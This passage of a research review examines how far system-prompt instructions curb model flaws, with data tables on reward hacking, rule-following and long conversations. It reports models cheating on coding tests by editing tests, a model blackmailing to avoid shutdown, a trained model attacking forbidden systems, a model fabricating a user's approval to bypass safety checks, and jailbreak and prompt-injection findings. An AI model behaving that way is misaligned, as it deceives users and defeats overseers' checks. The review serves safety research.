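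In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found a related limit in small networks that predict coin flips. A prefix could adapt a network trained on coins of every possible bias to a coin that lands on one particular side 80% of the time. But no prefix could fully adapt it to a coin that was equally likely to have that bias towards heads or towards tails, though retraining could. This is because evidence about a coin tends to narrow the network's predictions towards a single bias, and this task required it to allow for two.

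It is unclear how much of this holds for large models. Petrov and colleagues worked mostly with toy problems, and showed that added text can affect attention in later layers, though in a more restricted way than retraining can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This may be compatible with the original result, which concerns only the proportions of attention within one layer, but it suggests that the restriction matters less in practice. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, argues that for some models prompting could in principle produce almost any behaviour. Their earlier paper described weights for which this is impossible, so what prompting can achieve depends on the model.

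This limit doesn't affect most prompt patches. Any chatbot can write a paragraph without goblins or flattery, so the instruction only has to select something the model can already do. The limit applies when the fault is a missing ability. The line about counting letters in Claude 3.7's prompt could help only because the model could already number the letters one at a time.

Petrov and colleagues see an advantage in this limit, because a prompt can't destroy useful skills as retraining sometimes does. But they also conclude that if a prompt can't create a new skill, a model that gives harmful help in response to a jailbreak already had that skill, and its safety training had only masked it.

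### How far instructions reach into the layers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much instructions change a model's activations. They asked 17 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, the same 100 questions under each of 20 system prompts, and compared the results with those from the same questions with no system prompt.

Usama and Chang compared activations with and without the system prompt using centered kernel alignment. This measures how similar the two cases are in which words of the input have similar activations and which have different ones. A score of 1 means the pattern is identical and 0 means the patterns have nothing in common. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average score fell below 0.95.

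| Type of system prompt | Example | Average share of layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Answer as a Shakespearean actor, in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Be a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | Always refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

These averages cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights. The gap was just as clear in the larger ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%, and in Qwen 2.5 72B the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. The safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts, so length doesn't explain the difference. The effect seems to depend on how far the instruction takes the model from its usual style. The Shakespearean actor prompt altered 61.2% of layers, and the kindergarten teacher prompt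 altered 36.2%.

Usama and Chang then checked whether the models were failing to register the safety instructions. At each layer of the 14 smaller models, they trained a simple classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the change in activations. The classifiers were right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% for guessing. So the instruction is detectable in every layer, but safety prompts leave most of the computation largely unchanged. They argue that this explains why people can so often get around safety rules in system prompts.

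To show that the layers altered by the prompt matter, researchers had 17 models answer coding questions and replaced the activations in the five most altered layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the models, this changed the output's format more than doing the same to the five least altered layers.

### Does a shallow change mean a weak instruction?

The measurements are useful, but they don't support the conclusion about safety. The 100 questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing. A model told to answer as a Shakespearean actor has to change every answer, but a rule against helping with hacking requires no change to an answer about history, so it would alter few layers even if it worked perfectly. A rule against mentioning goblins would probably alter just as few in a conversation where the model was unlikely to mention them.

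The same problem affects Usama and Chang's most striking comparison. One of their four "safety" prompts actually removed all restrictions, yet the size of its effects varied across the layers in almost the same way as for the restrictive prompts, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that opposite instructions work through the same pathways. But the comparison covers how much each layer changed, not in which direction. Testing the claim would also require harmful requests, and they used none, so neither kind of prompt had much to restrict or allow. Their experiment with replaced activations doesn't test the claim either, because they measured whether the output looked like code, not whether the model refused.

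A small change in activations can still decide a model's answer, even if it barely registers on Usama and Chang's measure. Mathematically, that measure responds to roughly the square of a small change, so a shift one tenth the size can register as one hundredth. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a single "refusal direction", a fixed set of numbers, to a model's activations at one layer. Models then generally refused more of the requests they would otherwise have accepted, although the size of the effect varied a lot between model families.

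The choice of models also limits these findings. All 17 are open, and most are much smaller and older than the leading systems of late 2026. The results can't simply be extrapolated to larger models, because the effect of size differed between families. The share of altered layers levelled off at about 20% from 14 billion weights upwards in the Qwen family, but kept rising in the Llama family.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did use requests that a safety rule applies to, but they studied the models' answers, not their activations. They tested 13 models on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Using signal detection theory, a method from psychology, they separately measured how well a model's refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses in general.

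The system prompt mostly changed how readily the models refused. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing than when it prioritized answering. More precise instructions also made the models refuse more readily, but didn't reliably make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That ability depended far more on the model than on the prompt. For a model of average ability, the figures imply that switching from the prompts that prioritized answering to those that prioritized refusing would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

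The evidence is thin for the newest systems, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests. A small Llama model also did the first sort of the answers, and the final labels matched a human checker's on only 69% of a sample. Still, the pattern is what the conditioning account predicts. An instruction to refuse makes refusal more likely in every conversation, even when the request is harmless, so a developer who uses one to suppress dangerous answers will probably lose some good answers too.

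## How much do instructions reduce a known flaw in tests?

In experiments that compare the same model with and without an instruction against a flaw, the instruction's effect ranges from almost no improvement to nearly eliminating the flaw. In one experiment, the model misbehaved more often with the instruction. Most of this research concerns reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming or cheating. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing what the user asked. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

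### Telling o3 not to cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports one of the least successful attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same. METR tried four additions to the task text, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted the runs in which o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the text presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

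o3 often knew that users would not want this. After it had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the behaviour, but not all of it.

With 20 runs per wording, METR could have missed a modest effect. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. METR also chose a task on which o3 cheats unusually often. Across HCAST, a broader collection of its tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs.

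BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication that a software engineer carried out in a one-week project sprint in December 2025. The engineer ran o3 ten times per wording on a public version of the same task and used GPT-5 to judge whether each run was honest. o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original text. Adding a sentence that ruled out the obvious shortcut didn't help. When the engineer instead added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten.

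A drop from ten to three would happen by chance less than once in 300 experiments, so the warning probably had an effect. The size of that effect is uncertain, because three out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The engineer tested a single task, relied on one model as the judge, and called the effect brittle. The result doesn't contradict METR's, because METR asked o3 not to cheat but didn't threaten a penalty.

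### Strict wording on impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that stricter wording worked far better in some experiments. It took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the task description, so any program that followed the description would fail. Passing the tests was therefore evidence of cheating, and nobody had to judge the model's intentions.

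Zhong and colleagues first compared four wordings of the instructions on 103 self-contained programming problems. All four forbade the model to change the tests. The loosest also told it to pass them, and the second left that out. The third asked the model to point out flawed tests and explained that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told the model that if it found a flawed test, it should stop and explain the problem rather than tailor its code to pass.

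With the two loosest wordings, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the problems. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% (about one problem out of 103) and o3 on 33%. The demand to pass the tests can't have been the main cause of the cheating, because removing it left the rates above 85%. The wording made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did on the original, solvable problems.

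The same approach had much less effect on 349 tasks based on repairs to real software. On these tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Claude's drop is small enough to be chance.

### The results in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic ran a similar comparison for the system card of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote coding tasks that resembled real user requests but were impossible, for instance because of a hidden bug in a test. The added instruction was to write a general solution, keep the tests' expected answers out of the code, and say if the task was unreasonable or a test was wrong.

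This instruction cut the cheating rate by almost two thirds for Opus 4 and by more than four fifths for Sonnet 4, but had no effect on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic originally reported that, with the instruction, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 cheated 10% of the time. It later found an error and corrected these figures to 19% and 7%, so Sonnet 4, not Opus 4, followed the instruction better.

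Later models did not all respond as well. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on impossible coding problems, the instruction nearly halved that model's rate of cheating but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's only slightly. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated far less with the instruction, while Opus 4.6 cheated more.

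| Source | Model | Test | Runs or tasks | Instruction | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 | Speeding up a training script | 20 runs per wording | Use the intended method, don't cheat, or don't reward hack | Most runs | Most runs |
| BlueDot | o3 | The same task | 10 runs per wording | The obvious shortcut is not allowed | 100% | Essentially always |
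| BlueDot | o3 | The same task | 10 runs per wording | Cheating leads to disqualification | 100% | 30% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Self-contained problems | 103 tasks | Strict wording instead of loose | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3 | Self-contained problems | 103 tasks | Strict wording instead of loose | Over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Repairs to real software | 349 tasks | Strict wording instead of loose | 66% | 54% |
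| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repairs to real software | 349 tasks | Strict wording instead of loose | 55% | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Impossible coding tasks | Not given | Solve it generally and report bad tests | 78% | 80% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Impossible coding tasks | Not given | The same | 51% | 19% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Impossible coding tasks | Not given | The same | 51% | 7% |
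| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Not given | An instruction against hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Not given | An instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible computer-use tasks | Not given | An instruction against hacking | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible computer-use tasks | Not given | An instruction against hacking | 13.3% | 3.8% |

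The increase for Opus 4.6 may be due to chance, since it is under eight percentage points and the number of runs is unknown. But the result is no evidence that the instruction helped.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter cheating, because most of the tests used tasks that an honest model could not complete, and METR picked a task on which o3 was especially prone to cheat. A developer can learn more from comparing the last two columns than from either one alone.

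### Harmful answers

Instructions have worked much better against harmful answers, at least in Anthropic's own tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares models used through the API, without a system prompt, to the same models on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The test requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Some were harmful, and others were acceptable requests about sensitive subjects.

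| Model | Harmful requests it helped with, no prompt | With the claude.ai prompt | Harmless requests it refused, no prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by about 91% and Opus 5's by 60%. It also made every model refuse more harmless requests, as expected from Gupta and Tanwisuth's work, but the increase was less than one percentage point for each model. Anthropic graded the answers strictly, so some answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

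Fable 5.1 had the worst score of the four without the prompt and nearly the best with it. Claude.ai users would therefore not notice that the underlying model had become worse at this than its predecessors, but businesses using the API might. The prompt also helped in simulated conversations about child safety, raising the share in which Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout from 84% to 100%. Anthropic encourages API developers to add safeguards to their own system prompts.

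Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It said that updates to the claude.ai prompt "largely dealt with" this problem and some weaknesses in child safety.

The comparison is a weak test of prompt patches in two ways. It adds the whole claude.ai prompt at once, so it can't show which lines helped or whether a shorter prompt would work as well. The same company also wrote both the prompt and the test, so the prompt may cover the tested subjects better than it covers other subjects.

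### Wording and alternatives

Some of the disagreement comes from what the instructions told the models to do. METR's shorter requests ruled out cheating in general terms. The strictest wording in *ImpossibleBench* and Anthropic's instruction for Claude 4 both described the unwanted behaviour and told the model to report the problem instead. Giving the model this alternative matters when the task is impossible, because a model told only "don't cheat" still has an unfinished task.

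Two experiments gave models an explicit alternative to cheating. On the software repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by flagging it for a human. Adding this option to the strict wording lowered GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that the effect varied by company. When the researchers told models to give up on or skip tasks they couldn't do, OpenAI's and xAI's models cheated much less on average, but the other companies' models did not improve or got slightly worse. Developers therefore can't assume that wording that works on one company's models will work on another's.

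Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested instructions that named the exact exploit. They built eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a model had to record sales but could reach its quota only by recording invalid ones. In another, a customer service bot could improve its ratings by inviting feedback mainly from friendly customers. Naming the exploit reduced cheating on average for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose cheating rate was already low. Cheating fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in the two settings based on programming problems.

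Even a precise rule can fail, as BlueDot's sentence about the shortcut did. Every prompt wording in *ImpossibleBench* banned changing the tests, in capital letters, but more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating on one set of software repair tasks consisted of changing them. OpenAI's models more often cheated in ways that literally obeyed the ban. Banning one shortcut may therefore just lead a model to use another.

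Stating a rule's purpose sometimes fixes the flaw. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a customer service test in which the model found a way around a policy against modifications. The model stopped looking for loopholes when Anthropic stated that the policy was meant to prevent modifications by any route, including indirect ones. But Anthropic could write that clarification only because it had already seen the loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make the same point about their own instructions, and expect such rules to work less well in real use, where developers don't know every exploit in advance.

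The disqualification warning in BlueDot's replication gave no details of the exploit. The engineer noticed that o3 sometimes treated the task as a competition with a scoreboard, and guessed that the warning made it act as if someone were enforcing the rules. This fits the idea that instructions act as evidence that shifts a model towards one of the behaviours it has learned, but ten runs are too few to establish it.

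A reader's comment on BlueDot's post describes a similar pattern in a more serious setting. The reader had worked with a 2025 experiment in which models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown (recalled in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). The reader reported that warnings of negative consequences worked better than other approaches on every model they tried. Models were also more willing to report a concern through an official channel if it seemed likely to get results. The comment gives no rates, so it supports the idea only weakly.

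### The strength of the trained habit

The same instruction may also work less well if training has rewarded the behaviour more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. After the training, the models cheated 32% to 170% more often than before. The average increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. Naming the exploit also helped least on programming problems.

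This match is suggestive, but the researchers measured the two effects on different models. The programming problems were also impossible to solve honestly, which might have made the instruction less effective regardless of what the training had rewarded.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on example answers, exploited the scoring in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap, because the models' entire post-training differed.

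*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct example of a model breaking a rule because of a trained habit. The researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, they told the model that it had access to the real internet and that everything outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. The researchers did not measure how often the model attacked without the rule, so the rule may have reduced the attacks, but it did not prevent them.

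The strength of the trained habit may also explain why safety instructions worked so well on claude.ai. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and they already did so about 95% of the time without a prompt. An instruction to be careful reinforces that training, but one not to cheat may have to work against habits that earned high scores.

### Realistic tasks and newer models

*ImpossibleBench* offers the clearest sign that instructions lose strength in realistic work. For GPT-5, the gap in cheating between strict and loose wording shrank from 91 percentage points on simpler problems to 12 on software repairs. But the repairs also differed in other ways, since the models had to work across many files and had tools for running commands and editing code. Zhong and colleagues found that models with more tools generally cheated more on the repairs, and suspect this is because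 developers train them mostly with such tools. If so, training accounts for part of the apparent effect of realism.

Artificial tests can also make an instruction look more effective than it is, if the model detects the test and behaves well because of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. They note that this gives only a lower bound on how often models detect tests, because a model may do so without writing it down and several companies hide most of their models' reasoning. METR thought its version with real-world stakes was still obviously contrived, so o3 might have acted differently if the stakes had been convincing.

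Newer models follow these instructions better in some comparisons. GPT-5 responded to strict wording more than o3 did on the same problems, and Claude 4 models responded to an instruction that had no effect on Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, the model behind Fable 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier Claude models. But the improvement hasn't been steady. Opus 4.6 came after Opus 4, yet the instruction reduced its cheating on coding problems by only about a sixth. Anthropic may have changed the problems between the two system cards, so this comparison is rough.

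Models that follow instructions better can still have other flaws. Lynch and colleagues describe tests in which leading models in 2026 sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 occasionally worked around safety checks, in one case by making up a quotation in which the user approved a deletion. Anthropic's monitoring found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

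### Closing the loophole

Besides instructing or retraining a model, developers can often address reward hacking by making the exploit impossible. Thaman restricted what models could reach during a task, without lowering their task success. This reduced exploits by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%.

Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests in the software repair tasks. This brought cheating close to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided most of that decline. It worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by changing the tests despite written instructions not to, though other forms of cheating remained possible.

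Restricting access works only if the flaw requires something the developer controls, such as a file or a permission. A developer can lock a test file but has no equivalent way to stop a model from flattering a user.

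## Do instructions hold over long sessions, many rules and hostile users?

A developer who can't make a flaw impossible depends on the instruction working in every conversation. Most of the experiments above gave a model one task and a few rules. In real products, the system prompt may contain dozens of rules, a conversation may go on for fifty messages, and some users want the model to break the rules.

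### Many rules at once

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models from 2024 and early 2025 could follow many rules at once. The researchers added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a real text adventure game. Each rule told the model to output a particular text under a particular condition. The rules did not conflict, and the researchers triggered them one after another with messages that were not meant to trick the model. A run passed only if the model followed every rule, and there were 100 runs for each number of rules. The models did fairly well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew.

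Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a prompt has 30 rules that all apply to every answer, and the model keeps each one 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the model will keep all 30 rules in about 74% of answers (0.99^30). If they aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 70%, if no two failures ever occur in the same answer, to 99%, if they always occur together. To keep all 30 rules in 99% of answers, with independent failures, the model would have to keep each rule about 99.97% of the time.

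It is reasonable to treat failures of different rules as approximately independent. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types that a program could check. The average correlation between the failures of two rules was only 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, if a model writes the wrong number of sentences, it breaks every rule that refers to the sentence count.

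Rules can also be incompatible. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports a test that gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions, one of which was to answer in JSON, a data format for programs. The model obeyed that instruction, which made four of the others impossible to follow, and a more reliable model could not have followed all eight either.

Adding rules also makes a model less reliable on each rule it already has. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned a particular word. The table shows how often the models followed every rule. The last row shows how often a model would do so if it followed each rule 99% of the time, regardless of the number of rules.

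| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Constant 99% per rule, independent failures | 90.4% | 81.8% | 66.9% | 44.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5's figures start above those in the last row and end far below them. If its failures were independent, it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with ten rules and 96.5% with forty. Some of this decline may come from the task, since it gets harder to fit all the required words into a short essay as their number grows.

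Putting the rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message did not reliably improve compliance. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message improved compliance for two models, reduced it for two others, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

Recent models' results on a benchmark called IFScale are much more encouraging. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. With all 500, even the best models included only 68%. About a year later, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI products, repeated the test with newer models and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that they included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 still included 99% when given 5,000 words, although its score dipped at 4,000.

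Yet when Vasileva gave GPT-5.5 seven rules, it kept all of them less than half the time. It was the best of her 15 models, and 12 of them fell below half with three rules or fewer. Part of the difference is in the scoring, because IFScale counts the share of required words included, so a model that scores 99% on 5,000 words has still missed 50. The rules also differ, since a model can include a required word once and move on, but a length limit applies to the whole answer. Some of Vasileva's rules were also much stranger than anything in a normal product, such as making a sentence state its own word count. Even when given only one rule, the models kept it only about 71% of the time on average. Arize cautions that its result doesn't prove that models follow other kinds of instruction equally well.

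Bans on particular words held up best. In Vasileva's test, models followed such a ban 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time on average across the whole test. For a rule fixing the number of paragraphs, the figures were 100% and 40%. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment with a similar result. When the model had a demanding task to do at the same time, its compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while its compliance with requirements about the end of the answer fell most.

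These results suggest that a patch like OpenAI's ban on goblins will hold up better among many other rules than one like Anthropic's limit on words between tool calls. But the tests banned words that the models had no particular tendency to use, so they provide little evidence of how well a ban works against a trained habit.

Vasileva also tried to delay the collapse. Asking models to plan before writing did not help. Having them check and revise their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more rules. So a developer that keeps adding patches can't count on a second pass to make up for a long list of rules.

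### Long conversations

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of 50 turns, each consisting of a user's message and the model's answer. It tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on rules taken from real users' requests, such as avoiding pronouns or being snarky. The table shows how far compliance with all the rules in force fell between the first turn and the last.

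| Rules in the conversation | Average fall, all 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added over time | 63% | 40% |

When the researchers replaced an old rule with a new one, compliance returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. So a model can still follow a new instruction in a long conversation, but the instruction's effect weakens as more turns pass. After a replacement, compliance often fell faster than it had at the start.

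The decline can be steep in small models even over a few turns. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in 240 conversations of four to eight turns, in which a simulated user added, changed and withdrew rules. The model followed 88.7% of the active rules in the first turn and 65.3% in the eighth. Factors other than length may have contributed to the drop, because later turns could have more active rules (up to three) and a history of changes to track.

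*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) reports that larger models follow instructions more steadily. Zhu and Yuan gave each of seven recent models one rule to follow throughout a conversation and tested them at five points between the third turn and the twelfth. An answer passed only if it kept the rule and did what the user had just asked. Pass rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 94.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 90.4%. The average pass rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth.

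Their evidence on longer conversations is mixed. In a small test of three models, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 54% to 32.5%. Another test left out Gemini and scored only whether models kept the rule. Its six models averaged 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, and GPT-5.4 did not decline. In the main test, each model gave only 25 answers at each point, so one answer changes its score by four percentage points. GPT-5.4 judged the answers, including its own, although two other models largely agreed with its verdicts on a sample.

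Forgetting explains few of these failures. Whenever a model failed, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state its rule. It could do so in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the pattern was much the same without it. So if a user or developer checks a patch by asking the model what its instructions are, the model may state them correctly and still break them afterwards.

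Repeating the rule helps, though not always. After a reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied fully again in 53% of the conversations where it had failed, and the other models that had failed recovered in 67% to 100% of theirs. Zhu and Yuan also tried restating the rule at every turn, checking each answer and retrying if necessary. This raised Gemini's compliance at turn 12 from 54% to 78.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88% to 96%, but the models had to process 47% and 27% more text, respectively. Reminders also have to be up to date. When the researchers deliberately repeated a rule that the user had changed or withdrawn, models followed the outdated version in 26 of 35 cases.

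Asking a small model to write its own reminders can backfire. When Varshney and Yadav told Llama 3.1 8B to write down the current rules before each answer, the share of rules it followed fell from 79% to 59%. Its lists matched the current rules only 0.3% of the time. After the researchers trained the model to keep correct lists, its lists were correct in 92% of turns on familiar types of rule, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. As in Zhu and Yuan's test, the model could state the rules correctly and still not act on them.

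Naming an unwanted behaviour in order to forbid it may make a small model more likely to produce it. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a correct list of the rules in force, it followed withdrawn rules 15% of the time. When they added the withdrawn rules under a heading that said not to follow them, the figure rose to 38%. It is unknown whether this happens in the largest models, and the success of word bans in Vasileva's test suggests that it isn't a general rule.

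Most of these experiments used the kind of rules a user sets. A patch in the system prompt has higher priority and might last longer, but the rest of the conversation can still override it. Mu and colleagues filled the conversation with up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and checked whether models still followed their system prompts. GPT-4o did so in 55% of 504 cases and o3-mini in 82%. A small model that the researchers had trained themselves followed its system prompt less reliably when there were more examples spread over more turns.

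Behaviour that a developer has trained into the weights can also fade over a long conversation. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short, common exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training could degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI confirmed that the problem occurs in a deployed product, but didn't publish how often. Moving a safeguard from the prompt into the weights therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of long conversations.

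### Hostile users

A user who wants to break an instruction can keep trying. In Mu and colleagues' tests, one set of handwritten messages used various tactics to get models to do what their system prompts prohibited. o3-mini kept to the prohibition in 96.3% of these cases, GPT-4o in 92.1% and DeepSeek V3 in 42.0%. Even o3-mini's rate offers little protection against a persistent user. If each attempt has an independent 3.7% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but some rules may withstand every attempt a given person can think of.

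Much of the difference between these models comes from their training. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on examples of following system prompts, its average score on two sets of tests designed to make it break its rules rose from 54.9% to 83.2%, with the same rules. Improving this general ability strengthens all of a developer's patches at once. But Mu and colleagues note that earlier studies kept finding ways around prompt-based defences in real products, even when the prompt warned the model about attacks.

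Government testers have found that safeguards take longer to break than they used to, but still fail. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, reported that all the models it had examined were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

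Such safeguards usually combine trained refusals with filters and monitoring. If experts can defeat that combination within a working day, a developer shouldn't expect an instruction in the system prompt alone to stop them for longer.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that this type of attack will ever have a complete fix. In December 2025, it explained that a model has no firm internal boundary between the data it processes and the instructions it should follow. It advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage, for example by restricting what the model has access to. Prompt patches may therefore face hostile text even when the user is honest, such as when someone asks a model to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions.

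A successful jailbreak shows that the model can still produce the behaviour, as the formal work on rare behaviours would predict. It is poor evidence of how often ordinary users will see that behaviour, because they don't spend seven hours looking for a weakness.

Some flaws are unwanted habits, and the test for a habit is how often it appears in ordinary use. The goblin flaw, for example, was that the model brought up goblins when nobody had asked about them. A jailbreak that makes it talk about goblins doesn't show that the flaw remains, because anyone can get a model to do that by asking for a story about them. Dangerous help is different because the model's ability to provide it is itself the problem.

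### Average compliance or near-certainty

How reliable an instruction needs to be depends on how much harm a single failure does and whether anyone is trying to cause one. An instruction that fails in 1% of conversations is good enough if the failure is only a minor annoyance, such as an unwanted mention of a goblin, a stock phrase, excessive formatting or an overlong answer. The average failure rate is the right measure for these flaws.

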